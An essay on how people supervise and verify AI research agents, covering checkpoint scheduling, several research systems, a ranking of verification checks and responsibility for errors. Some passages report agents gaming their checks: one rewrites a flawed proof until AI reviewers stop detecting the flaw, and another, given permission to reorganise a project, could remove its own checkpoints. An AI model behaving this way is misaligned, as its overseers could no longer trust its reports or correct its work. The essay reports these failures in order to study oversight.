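Suppose a person can check a ten-stage task twice (*T* = 10, *K* = 2). The error in each stage equals that stage's distance from the last check. A check halves the error (κ = 0.5), and a check after stage *s* carries a penalty of 0.8 × *s*.

With checks after stages 3 and 7, the loss is the sum of four parts:

- Stages 1 to 3 start with errors of 1, 2 and 3, which the first check halves from 6 to 3.
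- Stages 4 to 7 start with errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which the second check halves from 10 to 5.
- Stages 8 to 10 have errors of 1, 2 and 3, and nobody reviews them, so all 6 remain.
- The checks cost 0.8 × (3 + 7) = 8.

The total is 22, the lowest possible with two checks.

| Checks after stages | Remaining error | Cost of checks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| 5 and 10 | 15 | 12 | 27 |
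| 4 and 7 | 14 | 8.8 | 22.8 |
| 3 and 7 | 14 | 8 | 22 |

The best schedule places human checks after the third and seventh stages and leaves the last three stages unreviewed. This final stretch is shorter than the four-stage gap before it, which the theorem allows.

The last three stages of a scientific paper probably include the conclusions, so leaving them unread would be unacceptable. They go unread in the model because a third check, after stage 10, would remove 3 units of error but add 8 units of loss for the check itself. The third check would be worthwhile if each unit of error mattered about 2.7 times as much. Luo and Ding recommend making the last check a final review and using the principle to place the earlier ones. If one of the two checks is fixed after stage 10, the best place for the other is after stage 4, which gives a total loss of 26.7.

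With the same numbers, one well-placed check provides most of the benefit, cutting the loss from 55 to 25.3. Two checks bring it to 22 and three to 21.8, but a fourth raises it to 22.5 because it adds more loss than it prevents. The theory takes *K* as given, and Luo and Ding leave the choice of *K* during a task to future research.

### Testing the schedules

Luo and Ding compared five schedules of three checks, plus a condition with no checks, on two tasks with ten stages each. In the first task, an agent wrote the related-work section for each of 40 machine-learning papers from only the title and abstract. In the second, an agent built ten web pages from short instructions. Language models simulated the human feedback and scored the results from 1 to 10, so no people reviewed the work.

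The reviewer's effort is measured for the papers by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the reviewer read, and for the web pages by the sum of the stage numbers at which the checks took place.

| Checks after stages | Gaps before checks | Papers: quality | Papers: cost | Web pages: quality | Web pages: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
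| 1, 3 and 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Three checks raised the average quality in both tasks, whenever they took place. The evidence about timing is weaker because, for the papers, the scores of the five schedules with checks differ by at most 0.2, and each has a standard error of 0.12 to 0.18. Late checks produced almost exactly the same quality as the best schedule but required more reading, because the reviewer reads everything written so far.

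Timing seems to have mattered more for the web pages, although there were only ten. Scores were much higher with checks after stages 1, 3 and 6 than with three early or three late checks. But the nearly even schedule (2, 5 and 8) did almost as well, and better than the schedule with the fastest-growing gaps (1, 4 and 9).

Luo and Ding conclude that the results agree with the principle, since the gaps between checks never shrink in the schedules with the best trade-offs between quality and cost. But the gaps never shrink in four of the five schedules they tested, including the nearly even one. The only exception, with checks after stages 7, 8 and 9, also leaves the agent unchecked for the first seven stages. A stronger test would include more schedules with shrinking gaps, such as checks after stages 4, 7 and 9.

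They also identify values of κ and the review cost for which the model selects the schedules that did well. This shows that the model can fit the results, but they didn't test whether values measured beforehand could predict which schedule would do best.

### Where science departs from the model

In the model, error means distance from what the person wanted, and the person knows what that is. The simulated reviewer of the related-work sections could compare each draft with the published section. A scientist reviewing a new hypothesis has no correct version to compare it with, and a study that exactly matches their expectations can still be wrong.

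In the model, a task also runs in a line from the first stage to the last. Britton and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which assessing results leads to new questions. A late result can overturn an early premise, as when a classifier turns out to recognise melanomas only because doctors had drawn ink marks around them. The reviewer then has to go back to the hypothesis. But under Luo and Ding's assumptions, a later check doesn't reduce the error in stages that an earlier check has already covered, so reading those stages again takes effort and has no benefit.

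Adding a late surprise to the ten-stage example changes the best schedule. Suppose the first results arrive at stage 8 and have a 30% chance of contradicting the hypothesis, in which case the loss rises by 20 if the agent carries on regardless. Checks after stages 3 and 7 come too early to catch this, so the expected loss rises from 22 to 28. Moving the second check to stage 8 lowers it to 22.3, assuming the reviewer notices the contradiction. If a second important result arrived at stage 9 and also needed an immediate check, a reviewer with only two checks would have to use them after stages 8 and 9. The gaps would then be eight stages and one, the reverse of the spacing that follows from the theorem.

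Some stages are also riskier than others. An agent may be more likely to make a mistake when it chooses a comparison group than when it formats a table, even if both come two stages after the last check.

Luo and Ding write that the principle applies directly to scientific work such as designing experiments, though they also call for studies to test this. "Directly" seems too strong. It makes sense to check the question and the protocol early, because they are short documents and everything else depends on them. But later checks should follow events that produce new evidence, such as the first results, even if the checks then come closer together.

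### How research systems hand over control

Google's Co-Scientist, which generates hypotheses, gives people control mainly at the beginning and the end. A scientist first states a research goal in ordinary language, with any preferences and constraints (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). AI agents then propose hypotheses, criticise and refine them, and rank them in a tournament of paired comparisons. The scientist can comment or add hypotheses during this process, and chooses what to test in the laboratory, where the work is most expensive.

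The tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, a score devised for chess that rises with each win. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses the system produced later had higher ratings. But these ratings come from the system's own comparisons, so they are weak evidence that the ideas are scientifically better.

The laboratory results are more persuasive, but they don't isolate what the system contributed. Experts took part in all three validation projects. In the search for leukaemia drugs, for example, they chose which of the system's predictions to test on cells. The successful tests are therefore evidence for the system and the experts together, and they don't show how the other suggestions would have performed. In a project on how bacteria acquire genes, the system proposed a mechanism that the researchers had already found but not published, so they could check its answer unusually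 well.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google workspace that involves the mathematician throughout. The mathematician first agrees on the research question and goals with a coordinating agent, and must approve the goals before any work starts. Other agents then pursue the goals in parallel, and the mathematician can message the coordinator at any time without interrupting their work.

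Automatic rules determine when the agents need help. A coding agent can't mark a program as finished until its tests pass and an AI reviewer accepts it. If the reviewer keeps rejecting the program, the coordinator tells the mathematician what went wrong and asks for ideas. Every AI reviewer assigned to a written report must approve it. If an agent can't get that approval, the system marks the work as unfinished and displays a warning.

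The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem in group theory. One group of agents tried to prove the statement and another tried to disprove it. The first result was a proof that an AI reviewer had rejected because of a gap. Lackenby read the proof and the objection, recognised a clever strategy, and knew how to fill the gap. The agents wrote up the corrected proof, and he generalised it. A final AI review found two small errors, which he fixed.

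The handoff worked because the system showed Lackenby a failed attempt and why it had failed. Software that displayed only approved work would have hidden the idea he needed. The handoff also depended on his expertise, and he said the system works best when users know the area. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues chose this case as an example of success, and they report that other users found the system less useful.

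They also describe how requests for help can fail. Occasionally an agent that can't repair a flawed argument keeps rewriting it until the AI reviewers no longer detect the flaw. The system then marks the report as complete without a warning. In other cases, the agents and reviewers disagree endlessly, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. Some users learned to recognise these loops and to trust the results less. Requiring a person to look after a fixed number of rounds would address the endless disagreements, but not the cases where the reviewers approve an argument that is still flawed.

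It is unclear how much the mathematician's involvement improves the results. For a benchmark test, the developers removed the opening conversation and the requests for help, and the system solved 23 of 48 very difficult problems by itself. They did not report a matching test with mathematicians taking part.

Dr. Claw takes a third approach and adds controls to existing coding agents. It divides a project into a graph of tasks and saves the files, the decisions and a record of what the agent did. At a checkpoint, or after a failure, the researcher can change the task, have the agent try again, or use the saved state to take over without starting again. They can also abort a running session. Song and colleagues acknowledge that another system, ResearStudio, is stronger in one respect, because its users can pause it at any moment instead of only at checkpoints.

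In a small test, Song and colleagues compared Dr. Claw with the same coding agent working without it. They counted how many of 21 expected elements, such as a limitations section, each study contained. Across three tasks, Dr. Claw produced 60 of 63 elements and the agent alone produced 55, a difference that could be due to chance. The count doesn't measure whether the content was correct. Both versions ran with approval requests switched off, so the test can't show whether human checkpoints help.

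Seven doctoral researchers in AI also rated working with Dr. Claw higher than working without AI or with ordinary chatbots. The study logged their work in Dr. Claw as it happened but relied on their memories for the other two conditions. They had also used Dr. Claw freely for three weeks beforehand. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that the system saves time.

### Who may propose, examine and resolve

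A checkpoint has little value if the person who finds a problem can't do anything about it. Zheng and colleagues address this in their 9A Framework, which consists of nine design questions. Three concern how a project is organised (activity, actor and authority), three concern how the participants coordinate (awareness, accountability and adaptability), and three concern how to evaluate the result (achievement, attribution and assurance).

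For accountability, the framework describes a loop in which someone proposes an idea, carries it out, examines the evidence and revises the work. Someone with the authority to decide then accepts, rejects or defers the idea and records the reason. In the melanoma study, an agent might propose leaving out blurred images. A second agent might object that melanomas are blurred more often than harmless moles. The researcher would then decide.

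The table applies these questions to the three systems, using their developers' descriptions.

| System | Who proposes | Who examines | Who resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | The scientist sets the goal, and agents and the scientist suggest hypotheses | Agents criticise and rank, and experts review the suggestions | The scientist chooses what to test |
| AI co-mathematician | The mathematician and the agents | AI reviewers, and the mathematician when they choose to look | The mathematician approves the goals, and AI reviewers approve each report |
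| Dr. Claw | The researcher sets the goal, and the software drafts a plan | The researcher at checkpoints, with optional automated checks | The researcher accepts, revises, retries or takes over |

In the co-mathematician, AI reviewers decide whether a report counts as complete. The mathematician can reject it, but needs to know that a completed report may contain errors. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues found that mathematicians tend to associate neat typesetting, which language models can easily produce, with rigorous reasoning. Their system therefore labels reports as working documents and adds margin notes on where claims came from.

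Zheng and colleagues point out that whoever selects the options can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. A scientist using Co-Scientist makes the final choice, but if they read only the ten highest-ranked hypotheses out of hundreds, the ranking has already eliminated most of the options. Reading a few randomly chosen lower-ranked hypotheses would give them some idea of what the ranking leaves out.

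The participants also don't all need the same information. Zheng and colleagues suggest giving a critic the claim, evidence and methods without the original researcher's full interpretation, so that the critic can reach a different explanation. Hiding a doctor's diagnosis from a model giving a second opinion serves the same purpose.

An agent's authority can change during a project. A researcher might require approval for every analysis at first, then only for unusual ones once the agent has proved reliable. Zheng and colleagues treat changing an approval rule as a decision that itself needs authorization. Otherwise, an agent with permission to reorganize the project could remove its own checkpoints.

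The framework is a way to describe designs, and Zheng and colleagues say nobody has yet tested its proposals in real scientific settings. They also warn that records and reviews add overhead, and that low-risk tasks with easily checked results may not need such elaborate arrangements.

### How often people still step in

The most detailed recent figures come from OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own researchers' use of coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

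OpenAI reported these figures itself, using an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluding those with uncertain outcomes. In the same report, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) noted that this claim also rests on the company's own metrics.

The intervention rate is also an imperfect measure of how many tasks needed human checks. Researchers intervened in over half of the successful tasks, but some interventions may have been unnecessary or only added a new request, so agents might have completed some of those tasks alone. Researchers may still have checked the other successful tasks without intervening. The rate excludes failed tasks, including any that failed because nobody stepped in.

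The amount of agent work limits how closely people can supervise it. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Researchers who did nothing but supervise would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. They also had other work, including setting research priorities, judging which results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI says people still make all of these decisions, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

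## What a reviewer of AI-produced research can check

A scientist who stops an agent at a checkpoint or receives its finished paper has to find out whether its claims are true. A computer can settle some claims in seconds, but for others the reviewer has only an expert's opinion or the agent's own assurance.

### A ranking of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that automate research, ranks eight kinds of check from strongest to weakest, based on how sound they are and how well they resist gaming. A check is sound if passing it means the claim is true, and it resists gaming if an agent can't pass it without being right.

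| Check, strongest first | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal proof that a computer verifies | The formal statement follows from its definitions | Whether that statement expresses the intended theorem, and whether the theorem is new |
| 2. Executable tests | The program or equation gives the right results on the tested cases | Other cases, and whether a wrong method produced the right result |
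| 3. Physical experiment or simulation | The sample or simulation has the measured property | Properties that nobody measured, and the reason for the result |
| 4. Tracing sources | The cited source exists and contains the evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| 5. A score from a model trained to recognise good work | The output resembles work that scored well | Whether the agent has learned to please the scorer |
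| 6. Expert judgment | A knowledgeable person found no decisive objection | Errors the expert couldn't see or didn't look for |
| 7. Agreement among AI agents | Several models gave the same answer | Whether they share the same mistake |
| 8. The model's own judgment | The model rates its work as good | Almost everything about the claim |

The checks are ranked by how little the agent can influence them, which is why expert judgment ranks below tracing sources. Good writing can persuade an expert of something false but has no effect on a proof checker. The last row is the weakest because the same model produces the work and grades it. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct from flawed results when it evaluated its own work.

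The ranking applies to individual claims, so one paper can receive several grades. Suppose an agent writes a paper claiming that its melanoma classifier is right on 91% of new images, that nobody has tried the method before, and that the classifier works by recognising the edge of the mole. A reviewer can confirm the first claim by running the code on images the agent never used, but the second needs a literature search and the third needs further experiments. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim in a paper often lends credibility to the others.

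The ranking also doesn't account for how much of a paper each check covers. A proof checker gives near certainty about one statement, while an expert gives weaker evidence about the whole paper, including whether the question was worth asking.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Some of the proofs also exist in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42%. If each family has one main result, about 156 results have a Lean proof and 216 do not.

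A mathematician reviewing a Lean proof can run the checker instead of following the argument, but still needs to compare the formal definitions and the final statement with the theorem in the paper. Suppose a theorem describes all objects with certain properties, and the formal definition accidentally includes two properties that contradict each other. No such object exists, so the statement is trivially true and Lean accepts the proof, but it proves nothing about the objects the mathematician had in mind.

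Without a Lean proof, the reviewer has to follow the whole argument, and one wrong sign can invalidate it. On 7 October, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs.

Early reports describe these corrections but mention no independent confirmation of a major result. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science, among the claims that mathematicians had not confirmed, and reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had not endorsed the findings. OpenAI says that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. For now, the Lean proofs are the closest thing to confirmation, but they don't show whether the results are new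 or important.

Knowing how many problems a model attempted helps a reviewer judge the unformalized results. In an invented example, a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. That adds 74 wrong proofs, so about one in five of its apparent solutions would be wrong. Results from a large collection of problems therefore need more checking than the model's error rate per problem might suggest.

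OpenAI disclosed how many problems it tried and estimated the computing power used, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for an average result. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company did not publish the prompts, although the advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Without the prompts, a mathematician can still judge a proof but can't tell how much help the model had in finding it.

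### The dispute over A-Lab's compounds

In experimental science, a reviewer usually can't tell from the paper alone whether a claim is true. Researchers reported in 2023 that A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how the compounds had been identified. Ding and colleagues cite the case as evidence that success in such a laboratory depends on identifying its products reliably.

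Physical experiments, the third-strongest kind of check, supported A-Lab's claims. The dispute was about how the compounds were identified from the measurements. Laboratories often identify a crystalline powder by directing X-rays at it and comparing the resulting pattern of peaks with those expected from different compounds, but two compounds can have very similar patterns.

Suppose a laboratory wants to make a new compound in which two metals occupy alternating positions in the crystal, and a known compound has the same metals mixed at random over those positions. The new compound's diffraction pattern may differ only by a few weak extra peaks, so software that looks for the best overall match can overlook their absence. The laboratory would then record the new compound when it had made the known one. The powder and the measurement would both be real, and repeating the experiment would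 give the same wrong answer.

Ding and colleagues note that a laboratory can misidentify a material if none of its instruments detects the feature that distinguishes it from another. More automation doesn't help, because nothing in the software's data indicates that anything is missing. A reviewer therefore needs the raw patterns and a list of the alternatives that the laboratory ruled out, and may need a second type of measurement. In another automated laboratory in the survey, optical measurements detect a change in the material and a separate structural analysis confirms what it has become.

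When a laboratory uses a language model to plan experiments, a reviewer can also check the model's explanation of the result. An agent can follow a correct procedure and get a real measurement, then explain it by a mechanism that the experiment never tested.

### What research systems release

Reviewers can run only the checks they have the materials for. Ding and colleagues recorded what was publicly available for 24 research systems. Most of these systems do computational research, where sharing everything should be easiest.

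| What the developers released or reported | Systems, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the results | 16 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| A method for checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. Running the same code with the same seed repeats those choices if the rest of the set-up matches. An execution trace records what the agent did, including its prompts, tool calls and outputs. Without either, a reviewer may run the published code, get a different result, and be unable to tell whether the original was a mistake or a lucky run. Only three of the nine systems in that row released seeds, and the other six released traces alone.

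Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the systems had public code, but they did not test whether the code runs. All nine systems with a novelty check used an automated literature search.

The survey also looked at nine systems described as feeding results back into the choice of the next step. In seven, that choice depends on an internal score or an automated reviewer. For the eighth, the developers claim such a loop, but their released material doesn't show how it works. Only CAMEO, a 2020 materials system that predates language-model agents, uses an outside measurement to choose the next experiment.

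These figures come from one person's reading of the papers. A second person reclassified a random sample of ten systems and agreed with the first on 90% of them for released materials, but on only 60% for the novelty method and for how developers selected results, and 50% for how autonomous the system was. Ding and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat the novelty and selection figures as indicating a direction rather than a precise rate.

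The second reader saw only the abstracts, while the first had read the full papers. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, and it makes the 90% hard to interpret, since Ding and colleagues say that abstracts rarely mention released code, seeds or traces. The comparison can't confirm the percentages in the table. Reclassifying just one of the 24 systems would also change a percentage by about four points. The broad pattern is more believable, because 20 systems released code and only nine released seeds or traces.

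### Errors that the output hides

A reviewer who sees only the finished result may notice that something is wrong but not know why. Wang and Wang (2026) tested this in *The Observability Gap* with an AI agent that wrote code for Blender, a 3D graphics program. The agent had to build a scene with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. One person commented on the pictures without seeing the code. A scene passed if it contained every object, each object stood on the ground and had a plausible size, and none overlapped.

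The researchers gave three groups of runs increasingly detailed instructions. Each group had ten runs, and none of the 30 produced a scene that passed. In the clearest example, the agent alternated between two mistakes:

- The code checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Trees and cars always touch the ground, so the program rejected every position until it ran out of time. The person saw a scene with no trees or cars.
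- After the person reported the missing objects, the agent rewrote the code. The trees and cars appeared, but the program no longer checked for collisions with the house, and the person saw objects overlapping.
- After the person reported the overlap, the agent included everything in the collision check again, and the first problem returned.

The person's comments were accurate each time, but they didn't help because several bugs can produce the same picture, and the agent fixed the visible symptom without finding its cause.

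Wang and Wang then added one instruction to the task, telling the agent to leave the ground out of the collision check. The agent succeeded within three rounds of feedback in all three new tests. The researchers supplied the diagnosis themselves, and nobody showed the code to the person giving feedback, although Ding and colleagues describe this as making the code visible. The result shows that the agent could write a working program once it had the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would have found the bug by reading the code.

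The comparison was also uneven, because the first three groups stopped after two rounds while the final tests could continue for a third. The study's explanation of the repeated failures is convincing, but it used one task, one evaluator and one family of models, so "none of 30" is not an estimate of how often such reviews fail elsewhere.

Access to the code may not be enough. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who used an agent that wrote code for them with people who used a chatbot but wrote the code themselves. Among those with the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. People understood more when the agent wrote simpler code. Like the novices, a scientist reviewing an agent's statistical program could see every line without recognising which one matters.

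Wang and Wang suggest giving reviewers something between the output and the full code, such as a summary of how the program ran. In their example, a note that the program had rejected every position and run out of time would have pointed towards the cause. For a data analysis, a similar summary could list how many records the program dropped at each step and which runs crashed.

### Two papers with working code and poor research

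A paper can pass every technical check and still be bad research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main questions from two unpublished papers. The agent could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's work.

Kirgis and colleagues preferred this to ordinary peer review, which is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

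An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 investigated two questions. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result.

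The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the data paper scored 1.

| | Persona paper | Data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evidence | The agent seemed to have hand-picked the five main traits, and barely justified its small training set | The validation was insufficient |
| Reasoning | One measure was weak and possibly circular | After a few signals failed, the agent concluded that no such signal could work |
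| Contribution | It was unclear why the approach mattered, since it did no better than an existing one | The paper offered little beyond earlier work |
| Writing | Constant hedging hid what the agent had done | Irrelevant engineering details hid the main points |

Rerunning the code would not have revealed most of these faults. The numbers in the papers came from the agent's experiments, but they didn't support interesting conclusions. The agent had also stopped exploring too soon. It planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods for the persona question, then settled on the first after five hours. For the data question, it rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never returned to the search, although it had about 110 hours left.

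The agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper. Over about 15 rounds of revision, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But it mixed the decisive problems with many small ones, and the working agent responded to most of them by adding caveats. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the working agent gave that opinion too much weight.

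Kirgis and colleagues caution that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as accurate as the AI reviewers, because both papers were bad. Testing whether AI reviewers can recognise poor research would require some good papers as well.

The human reviews have limits too. The two graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the lead researchers have also publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which they disclose as a possible bias. But the agent's own reviewer also rejected the papers, so bias seems unlikely to explain the whole result. A repeat of the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, also produced no novel contribution.

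The study used only two questions, too few to show how often agents fail at this kind of work. The researchers plan to test newer models. The study does show why expert judgment remains necessary despite its low rank. The experts found the problems in the choice of data and the reasoning, which running the code does little to check.

### More papers than anyone can read

Some AI systems write papers much faster than experts can read them. FARS (Fully Automated Research System) produced over 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents software that lets a person examine such a collection through linked charts before choosing which papers to read.

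AIMC combines the papers with scores and comments from an AI reviewer. A person might start with a chart of the scores, then check which weaknesses appear most often in the comments and whether they become rarer over time. Other charts compare research fields and show how the topics change. A final map plots each paper's novelty against its score to suggest which papers an expert should read first.

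AIMC's novelty measure shows only how unusual a paper is among the system's own papers. AIMC gives each keyword a value of 1 divided by its frequency in the collection, then averages these values for each paper. A paper with three keywords that have frequencies of 1, 2 and 20 gets a novelty score of (1 + 0.5 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.52. A paper on a subject that scientists have studied for decades can therefore score highly if FARS has not written about it before.

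The map's "impact" measure is the AI reviewer's score, so a paper in the "high-novelty, high-impact" corner has unusual keywords and a high score from that reviewer. It may be worth reading, but neither measure shows that it contains a discovery.

Pal and Mueller tried the software on the first 103 FARS papers. About 76% scored between 5 and 6, which they call acceptable. Papers with lower scores more often had comments about weak comparisons, missing related work and poor statistical testing. Because the same AI reviewer produced both the scores and the comments, this pattern helps explain how it reached its scores but is weak evidence about the papers' actual faults.

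The developers ran the trial as a demonstration. Pal and Mueller say that experts have not formally evaluated AIMC, and that errors in the AI-written papers and reviews may compound. A useful test would have experts read the papers AIMC recommends and an equal number chosen at random, without knowing which were which. If the recommended papers were no better, using the map would not save time.

Until someone runs such a test, a reviewer should also read a random sample of the papers, as with Co-Scientist's ranked hypotheses. Even if a reviewer read ten of the 103 papers at random and found no serious flaws, about 25 of the 103 could still be seriously flawed.

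### What to hand to the reviewer

Many of these problems are easier to find if the agent hands over more than a finished paper. The package below combines the checklist in Ding and colleagues' survey with lessons from the other cases. It would suit a computational study such as the melanoma project; a laboratory would also include its raw measurements and samples.

| Item | What to include | What the reviewer can then check |
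|---|---|---|
| Claim | Each claim in one sentence, with the evidence for it | Whether the conclusion goes further than the evidence |
| Data | The raw data, where they came from, and every exclusion | Whether the agent hand-picked cases or let test data into training |
| Code | Runnable programs, software versions, and the source and settings of any method used for comparison | Whether the results recur and the comparison is fair |
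| Seeds and traces | Seeds, model versions, prompts, tool calls, outputs and human interventions | Where an error entered the work |
| All runs | Every attempt, including failures, and the rule for choosing which to report | Whether the result is a lucky selection |
| Sources | The passage behind each cited claim, and the databases and terms used to check novelty | Whether the source supports the claim, and where an earlier paper could have escaped the search |
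| Known doubts | Unresolved objections, most serious first, and the checks nobody has done | Where to spend limited time |

Failed runs matter because an agent can try many analyses with little effort. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. If the agent tries 20 independent analyses, there is a 64% chance that at least one finds an effect. A paper that reports only an analysis that found an effect can have correct code, genuine data and a reproducible result, so the reviewer needs the other 19 to see the problem.

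The order of the doubts also matters, as the rejected papers showed. A list of 40 caveats doesn't help the reviewer much if the fatal one is number 27. For each serious doubt, the list should give the claim it threatens and the result that would settle it. In the melanoma study, the first doubt listed might be that nobody had tested the classifier on images without doctors' ink marks.

A separate agent or person should write this list, because the one that did the work may have missed its own mistakes. Ding and colleagues recommend the same separation for reviewing, so that no claim is accepted only by whatever produced it. A second copy of the same model would be less independent than a person or a different model.

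Ding and colleagues propose their checklist without testing whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. A long package could even make reviews worse if people take its length as a sign of quality. A reviewer with one hour could start with the main claim and the most serious doubt, then trace one number in the paper back through the code to the raw data.

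## Who is responsible when the result is wrong

A scientist with one hour to check an agent's paper will miss some errors, and so will a radiologist with a few seconds for each scan. Asking who is responsible can mean asking who had the task, who could have prevented the error, who is legally liable, or who must explain what happened, and these may be different people.

### One missed bleed

In this invented case, a patient arrives at an emergency department at night with signs of a stroke. A drug that dissolves clots could help, but it would make any bleeding in the brain much worse. The hospital's software checks the CT scan and reports no bleed. A radiologist with a long queue looks through the images, agrees and signs the report. The patient does have a small bleed, and being given the drug causes permanent brain damage.

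The developer had tested the software mostly on one make of scanner and said so in the manual. The hospital had since bought another make and never rechecked the software.

| | Radiologist | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the task? | Reading the scan and signing the report | Choosing the software, testing it on local scanners and staffing the night shift | Building and testing the software and stating its limits |
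| Who could have prevented the error? | Perhaps, with a slower reading | Yes, by testing the software on the new scanners | Yes, by testing more scanners or making the software reject unfamiliar ones |
| Who is legally liable? | Possibly, if a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed | Possibly, for its own failures and often for its employee's | Possibly, if the product was defective or the warning inadequate |
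| Who must explain it? | What they saw and why they signed | Why it relied on the software and what it had checked | Why the software missed the bleed |

The hospital probably had the best chance of preventing the error, even though the radiologist had the most obvious task. The hospital could have tested the software on past scans from the new machines at any time, whereas the radiologist had to notice the bleed during a busy night.

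Legal responsibility depends on what the patient can prove. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that malpractice claims in the United States and Germany generally require a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a causal link to the injury. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, notes that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, and that AI's opacity makes it harder to establish what caused an error. A patient may therefore find it easier to sue the radiologist than to show what went wrong in the software.

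### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

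One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known about the clogged filters that started the trouble.

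Elish's second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall, though they had enough time and altitude to do so. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus had started replacing the sensors on this model, but not yet on this plane. Elish argues that responsibility has not been distributed along with control. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software controls most of a flight.

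Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer error. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.

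These cases show that misplaced blame can happen, but Elish chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is. She also writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

The main reply is that somebody must be answerable. If no named person signs a diagnosis, the hospital and the developer can each blame the other. A named doctor can lose their licence and can explain the decision to the patient. Elish partly agrees, as she considers it reasonable to hold people accountable when machines can't be accountable to society in the same way. In *Responsibility beyond design*, Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2021) observe that ethical debate has focused mainly on how to design medical AI, and they turn to what physicians should do.

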